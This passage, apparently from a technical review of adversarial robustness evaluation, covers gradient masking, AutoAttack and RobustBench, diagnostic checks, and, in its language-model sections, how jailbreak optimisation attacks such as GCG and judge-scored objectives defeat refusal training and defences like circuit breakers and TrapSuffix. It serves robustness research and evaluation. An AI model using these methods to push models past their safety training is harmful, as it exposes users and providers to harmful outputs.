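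The attacks obtained a gradient they could use in a way that suited each defence. Where a component had no useful gradient, the attack used the real component in the forward pass and a smooth function that behaves similarly in the backward pass. If the component only cleans up an image, the substitute can return its input unchanged, because the cleaned image is close to the original. For random defences, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that process an image repeatedly, the attack searched over different variables, chosen so that the gradient did not have to pass through the repeated steps.

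Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. These figures are for the defences alone, though some papers also combined them with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

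### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020 evaluators had written guidelines for testing defences, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could misjudge a model's robustness. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, and proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with large steps and halve the size whenever progress stalls, each time returning to the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy and the other uses the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. A third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four fail.

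Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. For 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining model, the designers had reported a figure 0.03 points lower, using an attack that needed far more computation.

Each of the four attacks failed on some models. PGD with cross-entropy left one model with 89% robust accuracy, which the DLR version reduced to 0%. In their worst cases, Square Attack left robust accuracy 70 points higher than the best attack on the same model did, FAB 59 points higher, and the DLR version less than 12 points higher. Combining them works because they tend to fail on different models.

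RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts entries to keep out defences that only disable gradient attacks, and it accepts lower accuracy figures from attacks designed for a particular model. In July 2026 *VanillaBench* still described it as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. The newest robust models come closer than early ones to the ordinary accuracy of undefended networks, but the gap remains large, especially on harder image sets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

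RobustBench figures are upper bounds on robustness, as all attack results are. They seem to be fairly tight for networks with ordinary adversarial training. On the strongest photograph classifier that Yu and colleagues tested, accuracy was 65.95% after 100 steps of their attack and 65.87% after at least 4,900 steps of AutoAttack. The figures deserve less trust for unusual designs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, notes that no single procedure covers fixed models, randomised models, models that combine text and images, and AI agents. It also reports that evaluators had computed wrong gradients for defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

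The same mistake also appears in privacy research. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct a model's training data, and some defences change the gradients that these attacks follow. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that researchers kept testing these defences with fixed attacks and settings, so a defence could appear to protect privacy because the evaluation failed.

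### Diagnostic tests

Several quick tests can reveal a failed search. On the scaled classifier at ε = 0.2, a standard attack that starts from the original input fails although a successful perturbation exists. Here is what each test would show in this case.

| Test | Result | Does it raise the alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the perturbation | Attack still fails | Yes |
| Double the limit | Attack still fails | Yes |
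| Try many random points | About 1 in 85 breaks the model | Yes |
| Run a black-box search on the scores | Search succeeds | Yes |
| Take 10,000 steps instead of 10 | No change | No |
| Plot the loss at each step | Flat from the start | No |
| Compare one step with many | Both fail | No |

An attacker with **unlimited perturbation** can swap in a different picture, so the success rate should reach 100%. If it doesn't, the search is getting stuck. This test can miss searches that get stuck only at small limits. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence from 2024, passed a version of it because unlimited attacks on the model produced recognisable pictures of the target class. Attacks within the usual limit were still failing because the search got stuck rather than because the model resisted them.

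The test can also raise an alarm when a later attack doesn't lower the measured robust accuracy. Pintor and colleagues ran it on six published robust models, and unlimited attacks failed on some images for every model. They concluded that the evaluations were unreliable. For one of the six, AutoAttack gives a robust accuracy of 59.53%, and the later attack by Yu and colleagues did no better, at 59.70%. The alarm shows that the search can get stuck, but not how far robust accuracy would fall if the search were fixed.

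If robust accuracy keeps dropping as the attack takes more steps, the original attack stopped too early. Stable accuracy is weaker evidence, because extra steps also have no effect when the gradient is zero. *MemLoss* (2025), a training-method paper, reports that extra steps and random restarts barely lowered its model's accuracy, and concludes that the model does not mask its gradients. That conclusion needs support from a different kind of test, which the paper partly provides by also running AutoAttack.

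**Black-box against white-box.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should not do better. In Croce and Hein's results, one clearly did, on a network with a deliberately jagged activation function. The white-box attack FAB found no successful perturbations, and two versions of PGD left robust accuracy at 40% and 32%, but the black-box Square Attack reduced it to 20%. The network's designers had reported 52%. Pintor and colleagues later reduced the figure to 9% by smoothing the loss and taking more steps, so Square Attack, which had exposed the masking, was itself far from the best possible attack.

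RobustBench now uses this test and flags a model when Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. A flagged result can still be accurate. Croce and Hein tested a digit classifier that was certified robust on 93.32% of the test images. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97% and the best gradient attack only to 94.88%, which is a warning sign. But the full AutoAttack gave 93.96%, and given the certificate, that figure can be at most 0.64 points too high.

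When a black-box attack does worse than a white-box one, how strongly this counts against gradient masking depends on how strong the black-box attack is. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss from 16 or 32 nearby samples. The paper found masking in one model with a Laplace kernel and took the attack's weakness on the others as confirmation that they had none. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, relied on transfer attacks, which reuse perturbations made for another model. These had almost no effect while white-box attacks had a strong effect, which counts against masking. The study left black-box attacks that query the detector itself for later work.

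If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If the curve is flat, the search has stopped making progress, but it may have stopped at a poor point or never have moved from its starting point.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat many-step ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no perturbation limit fall short of 100% success, random sampling succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, and raising the perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate. They cautioned that the list may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat it as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject random noise, even though a model can mask its gradients without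 showing any of the five signs.

### Checking the search automatically

Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into six indicators that a program can compute from the attack itself.

| Indicator | What the program checks | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or produces an error | Substitute a smooth function on the way back |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more among very close inputs | Average over random draws |
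| Silent success | The search passed a working perturbation but did not return it | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement | Change the step size or take more steps |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation works on a stand-in model but not on the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | An attack with no limit fails | Change the loss |

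At least one indicator fired for each of seven defences whose evaluations were already known, or suspected, to be flawed. Repairing the evaluations brought robust accuracy down to between 0% and 9%. One of the defences, defensive distillation, is a training method that saturates the network's last layer much as multiplying by 1,000 saturates the linear classifier. Its robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% when the attack used the raw scores. No indicator fired for an undefended network, which had 0% robust accuracy, or for an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

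The experiments also show that a scale-invariant loss can fail. One defence adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs. On images unlike its training data, all its scores are nearly equal, so the DLR loss divides by a number close to zero. This defence had 20% robust accuracy under the DLR attack and 2% under the cross-entropy attack.

Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing. If no indicator fires, the evaluation is free of six known problems, but a stronger attack may still exist. The last two repairs also need a person to work out which loss suits the defence.

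### Planting a weakness

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the planted-weakness test of Zimmermann and colleagues, which also shows how far an attack falls short. On the classifier whose reported accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%, the original attack found the planted perturbation for only 4% of the images.

The two flawed evaluations that passed the test show its limits. In one, the attack was sound, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the model's own prediction instead of away from the correct label. On images that the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted model is always right on unaltered images, so this error made no difference in the test. In the other, the planted weakness was too easy to find, since random guessing found it more than 75% of the time.

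The test's difficulty therefore needs tuning. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack finds nearly every planted weakness. If random search then does about as well as the attack, passing doesn't show that the attack is strong. Defences that reject suspicious inputs need a second version of the test, in which the attack must find a perturbation that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector can pass the ordinary version but should fail this one.

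### Measuring the attack instead of the model

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, rank attacks by how close they come to the best known result. They plot robust accuracy against the limit ε for each attack, and a stronger attack gives a lower curve. For comparison, they build an imaginary best attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. An attack's optimality on a model is

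(ρ × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ × ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Here ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy, and ε₀ is the limit at which the best attack breaks every image. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best attack on every image, and 0 means it found no adversarial examples up to ε₀.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest changes known to fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4 brightness levels. Then ε₀ is 4, and the area under the best curve is the average of these distances, 2.5. If another attack needs changes of 2, 3 and 4 levels on the first three images and fails on the last, which counts as ε₀, its area is (2 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.25. Its optimality is (4 − 3.25)/(4 − 2.5), or 50%.

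Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. None scored 100%, and versions of the same attack could score very differently. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with the total change to all pixels limited, Croce and Hein's step-size-free PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in another library. That library restarted the search five times by default instead of once, which used up the budget. On larger photographs with other limits, the original code scored below 40%, while a third library's version, which used the DLR loss, scored above 95%.

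A paper that reports only which attack it used therefore leaves out important information. The score is also a limited measure of the attack's strength, because the best known change may not be the smallest possible, and a high average over a handful of models does not guarantee success against a new defence.

### When the attack breaks its own rules

An evaluation can also make a model look weaker than it is. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a classifier that looks at several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The paper reported 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, at the usual limit of 8/255. In November 2024, a team of attackers reported reducing that to almost zero.

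*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its limit of 8/255. Fort, one of the defence's two designers, found that the attack ran in rounds and that each round applied the limit to changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The changes reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, they could reach 160/255, or 20 times the limit. Fort's own attack, kept within the limit, left more than 20% robust accuracy on a stronger version of the model, a result he called preliminary.

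Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) accepted Fort's correction. In their revised report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, they reported that they had exceeded the limit by a factor of ten and presented new attacks that stayed within it. The new attacks reduced robust accuracy on 100 test images from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10.

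They also showed why AutoAttack had stopped at 48% and 62%. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the model's randomness. The rule that combined the layers' predictions masked the gradients further. The original evaluation passed the planted-weakness test only 60% of the time, which would also have been a warning. The new attack replaced the combining rule with a plain average, averaged the gradient over many random draws, took more steps and used a margin loss. They then applied the resulting perturbations to the real defence.

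Both sides now agree that the first attack was invalid and that the defence is not worthless. Fort's figure of more than 20% and the attackers' 14% come from different versions of the model, so they do not conflict. Both are upper bounds far below the 48% that the defence first appeared to have. The early claim of almost zero was wrong for the model as tested, but it was closer to the corrected result than AutoAttack's figure.

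To prevent a repeat, Zhang and colleagues had the attack save its finished images to disk. A separate program then loaded them and tested them against the original images and the original defence.

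## What does the objective value an attack reaches tell us?

How much we can learn from an objective value depends on how closely it follows the behaviour the attacker wants. This relation is simple enough to work out on paper for image classifiers, but it is looser for language models, and researchers have had to measure it.

### Cross-entropy, margin and distance

Let z_i be the score that a classifier gives to class i, and let y be the correct class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, write the two usual losses as

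cross-entropy = log(Σ e^(z_i)) − z_y

margin loss = (highest z_i among the wrong classes) − z_y

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so the model's answer is wrong once the search pushes it above zero.

Cross-entropy shows less clearly whether the model's answer is wrong. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With ten classes, a value above ln 10, or about 2.30, means that p is below 0.1, so some other class must have a higher probability and the answer is wrong. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) marks this threshold on its plots. A value below ln 2, or about 0.69, means that p is above one half and the answer is right.

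A cross-entropy loss between 0.69 and 2.30 does not show whether the model classifies the input correctly. If the correct class has probability p = 0.40 and the nine wrong classes share the rest equally, the loss is 0.92 and the model is right. If p is 0.45 and one wrong class has probability 0.50, the loss is only 0.80 and the model is wrong. An attack that keeps the input with the highest loss would therefore discard the misclassified input and keep the correctly classified one.

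Neither loss can be used to compare how robust two models are. Multiplying every score by 1,000, as in the saturated linear classifier, changes both losses but none of the model's answers. Ordinary training also leaves networks with different scales, so a network whose margin stays at 5 under attack is not necessarily harder to break than one whose margin falls to 2. For a single model and input, the losses do show whether a longer or different search got further.

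Distances can be compared across models because they are measured in the units of the input. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) defines the minimum adversarial distortion as the distance from an input to the nearest valid input that the model gets wrong. Rescaling the model's scores doesn't change this distance. Two models' average distances are comparable if the evaluator uses the same test inputs and the same measure of distance for both.

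An attack gives only an upper limit on this distance, and the gap between that limit and the true distance varies from one network to another. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, ran Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack on three networks and changed only how they chose its ten starting points. The average L2 distance fell from 2.27 to 2.25 on handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10, and from 1.58 to 1.32 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. If two ImageNet networks differ by 10% in average distance, a reader can't rank them without some reason to think the attack overestimated the distance equally on both.

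For small networks, an exact solver can, given enough time, either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. Tjeng and colleagues encode the whole network as an optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose state is uncertain. For one digit classifier, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, their solver found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the others had none.

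### When every restart ends at the same value

Without an exact solver, evaluators often judge a search by whether its restarts reach similar losses. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 100,000 times on each image, and the final losses were similar. But the loss dropped along the line between two end points, so the runs had not all found the same maximum.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" argues that if gradient methods could reach much higher maxima, some of its attack runs would have found one. It compares limiting the attacker to gradient methods with the assumption in cryptography that an attacker has limited computing power.

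The experiment limits how often a random start leads to a higher maximum, but not how much higher that maximum could be. If 100,000 independent starts all miss a higher maximum, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three starts in 100,000 lead to one. This is weak reassurance for a small colour image, because the permitted set has 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the search finds a higher maximum only when 20 particular pixel values start in the upper half of their ranges. About one start in a million meets this condition, so 100,000 starts would all miss it nine times out of ten.

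Runs can also agree because they all miss the same successful attack. Gowal and colleagues describe a linear classifier with one input and three classes. Suppose the attacker can change the input by any δ from −1 to 1, and the correct class leads class B by 1 − 0.9δ and class C by 1 + 1.2δ. The margin is the smaller of the two leads. From any start above zero, class B is closer, so the search raises δ to 1 and stops at a margin of 0.1, where the model is still correct. From any start below zero, it lowers δ to −1 and reaches a margin of −0.2, which is a successful attack. Two random starts both end at 0.1 a quarter of the time, and the evaluator then sees perfect agreement and wrongly reports that the input is robust.

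Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, runs a separate search against each wrong class. For linear models, it always finds the best attack if the permitted set is convex and each wrong class gets at least one run. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, and they say that one can construct artificial examples where either method beats the other.

In deep networks, random starts may also be less varied than they look. Tashiro and colleagues measured how far apart the model's scores were at different starting points. The average distance was 0.38 for ordinary random starts and 6.41 when they first took two steps that pushed the scores in a random direction. With the same amount of computing, the more varied starts reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues from 46.06% to 44.45%, and a tuned version reduced it to 44.00%. MultiTargeted reached 44.03% on the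 same network. The clustering argument was therefore wrong for about two images in a hundred, so it is a reasonable rule of thumb for that network.

It fails badly on some others. Mosbach and colleagues tested logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large scores during training. They used images of handwritten digits and let the attack change each pixel by up to 0.3. The table shows accuracy on the same 1,000 images under three versions of PGD.

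| Network | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Restarts alone cut the logit-squeezing network's accuracy under attack from 39% to 5%. Plots of the final loss on single images for a network trained with a related defence show why. On some images, only rare starts crossed the 2.30 threshold, so ten starts would probably all have failed. The extra starts lowered even the adversarially trained network's accuracy by almost five points, so the tight clustering of final losses on a handful of images does not carry over to a whole test set.

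When repeated runs of one attack reach similar objective values, they show that the attack reliably reaches the highest value it can find, which may be below the true maximum. Agreement between attacks with different losses, targets and starting points is better evidence that the value is near the maximum, but only a certificate or an exact solver gives an upper bound. When Tjeng and colleagues compared their exact solver with a strong gradient attack, the solver found more adversarial examples on every type of network they tried.

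### The loss for a target reply

Like greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), most optimisation attacks on language models try to make a target opening probable. For a target of n tokens t₁ to t_n, the target-reply loss is

−(1/n) × Σ log p(t_i | prompt, t₁ … t_(i−1))

Each probability is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier target tokens. This can hide a failure at the start of the reply, as two made-up prompts with a 20-token target show.

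| | Probability of first token | Probability of each later token | Mean loss | Chance of sampling the whole target | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.8% | Almost certainly starts differently |
| Prompt B | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.24 | 0.8% | Produces the target |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Under prompt B that is always the target token, because its probability of 0.787 is more than one half. Under prompt A, some other first token almost certainly has a probability above 0.01, and in a model trained to refuse, that token usually starts a refusal. The high probabilities of the other 19 target tokens then don't affect the output, because they apply only if the response begins with the first target token. About 96% of prompt A's total loss comes from the first token, but averaging spreads it over all 20.

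A much lower loss would remove the ambiguity. If the token losses sum to less than ln 2, the whole target has a probability above one half. Every token in it then does too, so greedy decoding produces the target. For 20 tokens, the sum is below ln 2 when the mean loss is below about 0.035, roughly a seventh of the value in the table.

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found the prompt A pattern in practice. They recorded the loss of every candidate string that GCG tried against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model trained to refuse harmful requests. Some strings with low loss failed, and many with higher loss succeeded. In the low-loss failures, the first token had a far higher loss than the rest. GCG normally keeps only the string with the lowest loss, which worked for 20% of 30 harmful requests. When they tested all the candidates, at least one worked for 77% of the requests. Part of the rise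 comes from having many more attempts, but GCG had already tried the additional successful strings and discarded them because a string that failed had a lower loss.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, found the same thing in a smaller test. They sampled 50 strings every 25 steps of a 500-step search, and the string with the highest success rate did not have the lowest loss. They also attributed this to the first few tokens and proposed giving those tokens more weight.

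Putting more weight on the opening does not fix a second problem, which is that a model can produce the target opening without going on to say anything harmful. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows an attack on Google's open model Gemma that raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly.

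The loss still gives some information about whether an attack will succeed. Liao and Sun noted that strings with lower loss were more likely to succeed. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, used the same kind of loss to guide a language model that rewrites the attacker's prompts. Their target was a version of Llama 3 8B defended with circuit breakers, a fine-tuning method meant to disrupt the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful text. Successful attempts had lower loss on average than failed ones, at the start and end of the search. But the loss stayed high throughout, and the successful replies did not begin with the target opening.

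Both findings can be true because one is about averages and the other is about individual strings. A lower loss makes success more likely on a given model, so it is useful for guiding a search but a poor basis for choosing the final string. A high final loss also does not show that the model would refuse.

### Scoring the replies themselves

Geisler and colleagues call the target-reply loss inconsistent, meaning that a better value need not be a stronger attack. Even a perfect optimiser could minimise it and fail. They replace it with the average score that a judge would give to the model's replies:

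maximise over prompts x: the expected value of judge(reply), for replies sampled from the model given x

If the judge returns a well-calibrated probability that a reply is harmful, this average is the probability that the prompt produces a harmful reply.

The average has no convenient gradient because the replies are discrete text. At each step, the method therefore collects up to four replies: the old target opening, a random sample, the greedy reply, and the most probable harmful reply seen so far. The judge scores them, and the method changes the prompt to make replies with above-average scores more probable and the others less so.

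They kept the rest of GCG unchanged and tested both objectives on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark.

| Model | Target-reply loss | Judged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

The last row matters most for robustness, because a 2% attack success rate makes the defence look effective. The abstract gives a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which the attack had already beaten the undefended model, and the attack starts from harmful replies collected from that model. The figure comparable to the 2% is 23%. The objective only partly explains the 2%, since Sabbaghi and colleagues reached 44% on their 50 requests with the target-reply loss by searching over readable prompts instead of strings of arbitrary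 tokens.

The gains varied. With a version of PGD adapted to text, the new objective raised success on Llama 2 7B only from 17% to 22%. Adding a random reply to the target opening did not help alone. Most of the improvement came after the method also used the most probable harmful reply and the greedy reply.

The judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they gave the search almost no direction when every reply was harmless, much like a classifier's saturated loss. Geisler and colleagues partly get around this by scoring shorter pieces of each reply. The same judge guided the GCG search and made the final verdict, so the search could have exploited the judge's mistakes, although Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of replies.

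In principle, readers can compare values of this objective across models, as they can distances, if the judge and sampling settings are the same. Estimating the probability of harm requires fresh replies to the final prompt, because the four replies used during the search are not a random sample. The published success rates use one greedy reply per request, which can be harmful when most sampled replies are not, or harmless when most of them are harmful.

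### A loss that falls while the attack keeps failing

Since so many attacks follow the same loss, a defender can train the model to make that loss misleading. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the model so that strings containing certain tokens, chosen because they are rare in ordinary text, have a lower target-reply loss than similar random strings. The training also turns the gradient towards these trap tokens and stops the loss on strings containing them from falling far enough to allow a jailbreak. It favours harmless replies without refusal phrases too, so attacks that stop when refusals disappear stop too early. A search should end up either stuck or with trap tokens in its string, which identify it as an attack.

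In one test, GCG attacked a defended version of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, with full knowledge of the trap tokens and an increasing number of steps.

| Steps | Mean loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.190 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.070 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.952 | 0% |

These results are evidence only that extra effort spent on this loss doesn't help the attacker. Du and colleagues read them more broadly, as evidence that extra effort in general doesn't help. A loss of 0.952 is above ln 2, so it doesn't even show that the model would produce the target opening. The defence was also trained to separate the loss from the behaviour, so we should expect the loss to fall without any successes whether or not the model has other weaknesses.

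Strings that the team had optimised on the undefended models also failed on the defended ones. This does point to real resistance, because the defence had no influence on that search. But the evidence is modest, since any fine-tuning can disrupt strings made for an earlier version of a model.

The published success rate also depends on how successes are counted. It excludes an attempt that draws out a harmful reply if the string contains a trap token, which makes the attempt traceable. Across five attacks and three models, with 100 requests for each combination, 124 attempts produced harmful replies, and 109 of those were traceable. The published average success rate is 0.01, or about 1%, although the abstract gives it as below 0.01%. Counting every harmful reply gives about 8%, compared with 53% without the defence. That is a large improvement, but a provider gets the 1% rate only if it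 checks each prompt for trap tokens and acts on the result.

Before calling this robustness, a reader needs to know the rate of all harmful replies, traceable or not, and the results of attacks that do not follow the loss the defence was built to distort. The knowledgeable attacker in these tests used only GCG on one model. In the test that varied how many trap tokens the attacker knew, it had no successes on 25 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. An obvious next attack would use an objective based on judged replies, given its success against circuit breakers. Others would search over readable prompts or start from strings that already work on the undefended model. If several of these attacks also failed, the 0% would be much stronger evidence that the model is robust.

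### Loss patterns and what they license

| Pattern at the end of the search | What a reader may conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Margin below zero on a permitted input | The model fails on that input | Nothing more for that input |
| Cross-entropy between ln 2 and the log of the number of classes | Nothing about the verdict | The predicted label |
| All restarts of one method agree and the model is still right | The method has reached its own ceiling | Other losses, targets and starting points |
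| A few restarts do far better than the rest | The search is unreliable on this model | Many more restarts, and other methods |
| Smallest distance found by an attack | The true minimum is no larger | A stronger attack, or an exact solver for a small network |
| Target-reply loss, summed over tokens, below 0.69 | Greedy decoding produces the target opening | Whether the rest of the reply is harmful |
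| Low mean target-reply loss, but the model refuses | The attack failed, possibly at the first token | Loss of each token, and the other candidate strings |
| Target-reply loss keeps falling and success stays at 0% | More effort on this loss is not helping | An attack that scores replies, and a count of all harmful replies |

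## What can be learned from the perturbation itself?

The objective value depends on the loss the attacker chose, but the perturbation is a change to an input that anyone can measure and inspect. Its size shows how close the input was to a failure, and its structure gives clues about what the model relies on. With language models, researchers can also trace the perturbation's effects inside the network.

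### Size

Robust accuracy at a single perturbation limit doesn't show how far each input is from failing. The table lists the smallest change that makes each of two made-up classifiers misclassify each of the same five images.

| Classifier | Smallest breaking changes, in brightness levels | Accuracy at a limit of 8 | Accuracy at a limit of 12 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 100% | 0% | 9.4 |
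| B | 2, 6, 14, 16, 20 | 60% | 60% | 11.6 |

At the usual limit of eight levels, A looks much better than B. With a slightly higher limit, an attacker breaks A on every image, while B still gets three of the five right. B's average distance is higher, but the average doesn't show that two of its images are very easy to break. Only the full list of distances shows all of this.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plotted the share of inputs still classified correctly against the limit on perturbation size, and used these curves to compare published defences. Moving the limit away from the RobustBench value changed the rank of nearly every defence. Seventeen CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2 limits, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞ limits. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the gap between each model's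 curve and the best curve any tested model reaches. This avoids picking one limit, but it sums the gaps over all sizes, so a developer who knows which size matters is still better off reading the curve at that size.

The distances behind these curves are only upper limits, so if the attack is weaker against one of the models, two measured curves can cross even though the true curves don't.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, report a case where testing at a single small limit would mislead, because a gain in robustness disappeared at slightly larger limits. The gain came from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% at a limit of 1/255, but only from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255. At 5/255, accuracy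 was 0.7% with or without it. An adversarially trained network still had 83.2% robust accuracy at 3/255.

### Noise and recognisable shapes

Perturbations that fool ordinary image classifiers usually look like noise, while perturbations that fool adversarially trained classifiers often resemble the class the model wrongly predicts. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain the difference with a simple model that can be worked through by hand.

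Suppose each input has a label of +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features each equal 0.03 times the label, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these weak features is almost useless alone, but the noise mostly cancels when a classifier averages them. The average is 0.03 times the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

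An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time, although each shift is tiny compared with the natural noise. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right just 95% of the time, but to change its answer the attacker has to move that feature, the one that clearly marks the class, by at least 1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on data like these, any classifier with more than 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

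On real photographs, the gradients of adversarially trained networks match what people see in an image much better than those of ordinary networks. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) used an optimiser to change images so that the score of a chosen class rose. With an ordinary network, the result is usually a grainy version of the original, while with an adversarially trained one it closely resembles the chosen class. They found the same effect in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, so it isn't specific to adversarial training.

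### Are the noise-like patterns real features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weak features in this toy model have counterparts in real data. They called these counterparts non-robust features, meaning patterns that predict the class but that people can't make sense of and a small change can reverse.

1. Take a training photograph and use PGD to make a trained classifier give a chosen wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.
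2. Label the altered picture "dog", although a person still sees a cat.
3. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
4. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network reached 62.0%. The visible content of the training pictures didn't help predict the labels, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. In a harder version, every class received the label of the next class in the list, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer. The network still reached 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that models trained only on nonrobust features also do well above chance on medical images.

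The main critics, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are useful for ordinary training with labels but much less useful for other kinds of training, such as learning to fill in hidden parts of an image. Human-recognisable features transfer well between these kinds of training. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

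Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection in 2019. He made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not separately trained copies of it, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit flaws specific to one network, which Crawford and colleagues call bugs.

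To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting parameters. They count a perturbation as using features of the data if it changes the copies' answers about as much as a real change of class would, and as a bug if the answers barely change. The table gives the share of successful attacks that changed the copies' answers less than a tenth as much as a real change of class would.

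| Network | Limit | Robust accuracy | Share of successful attacks that look like bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

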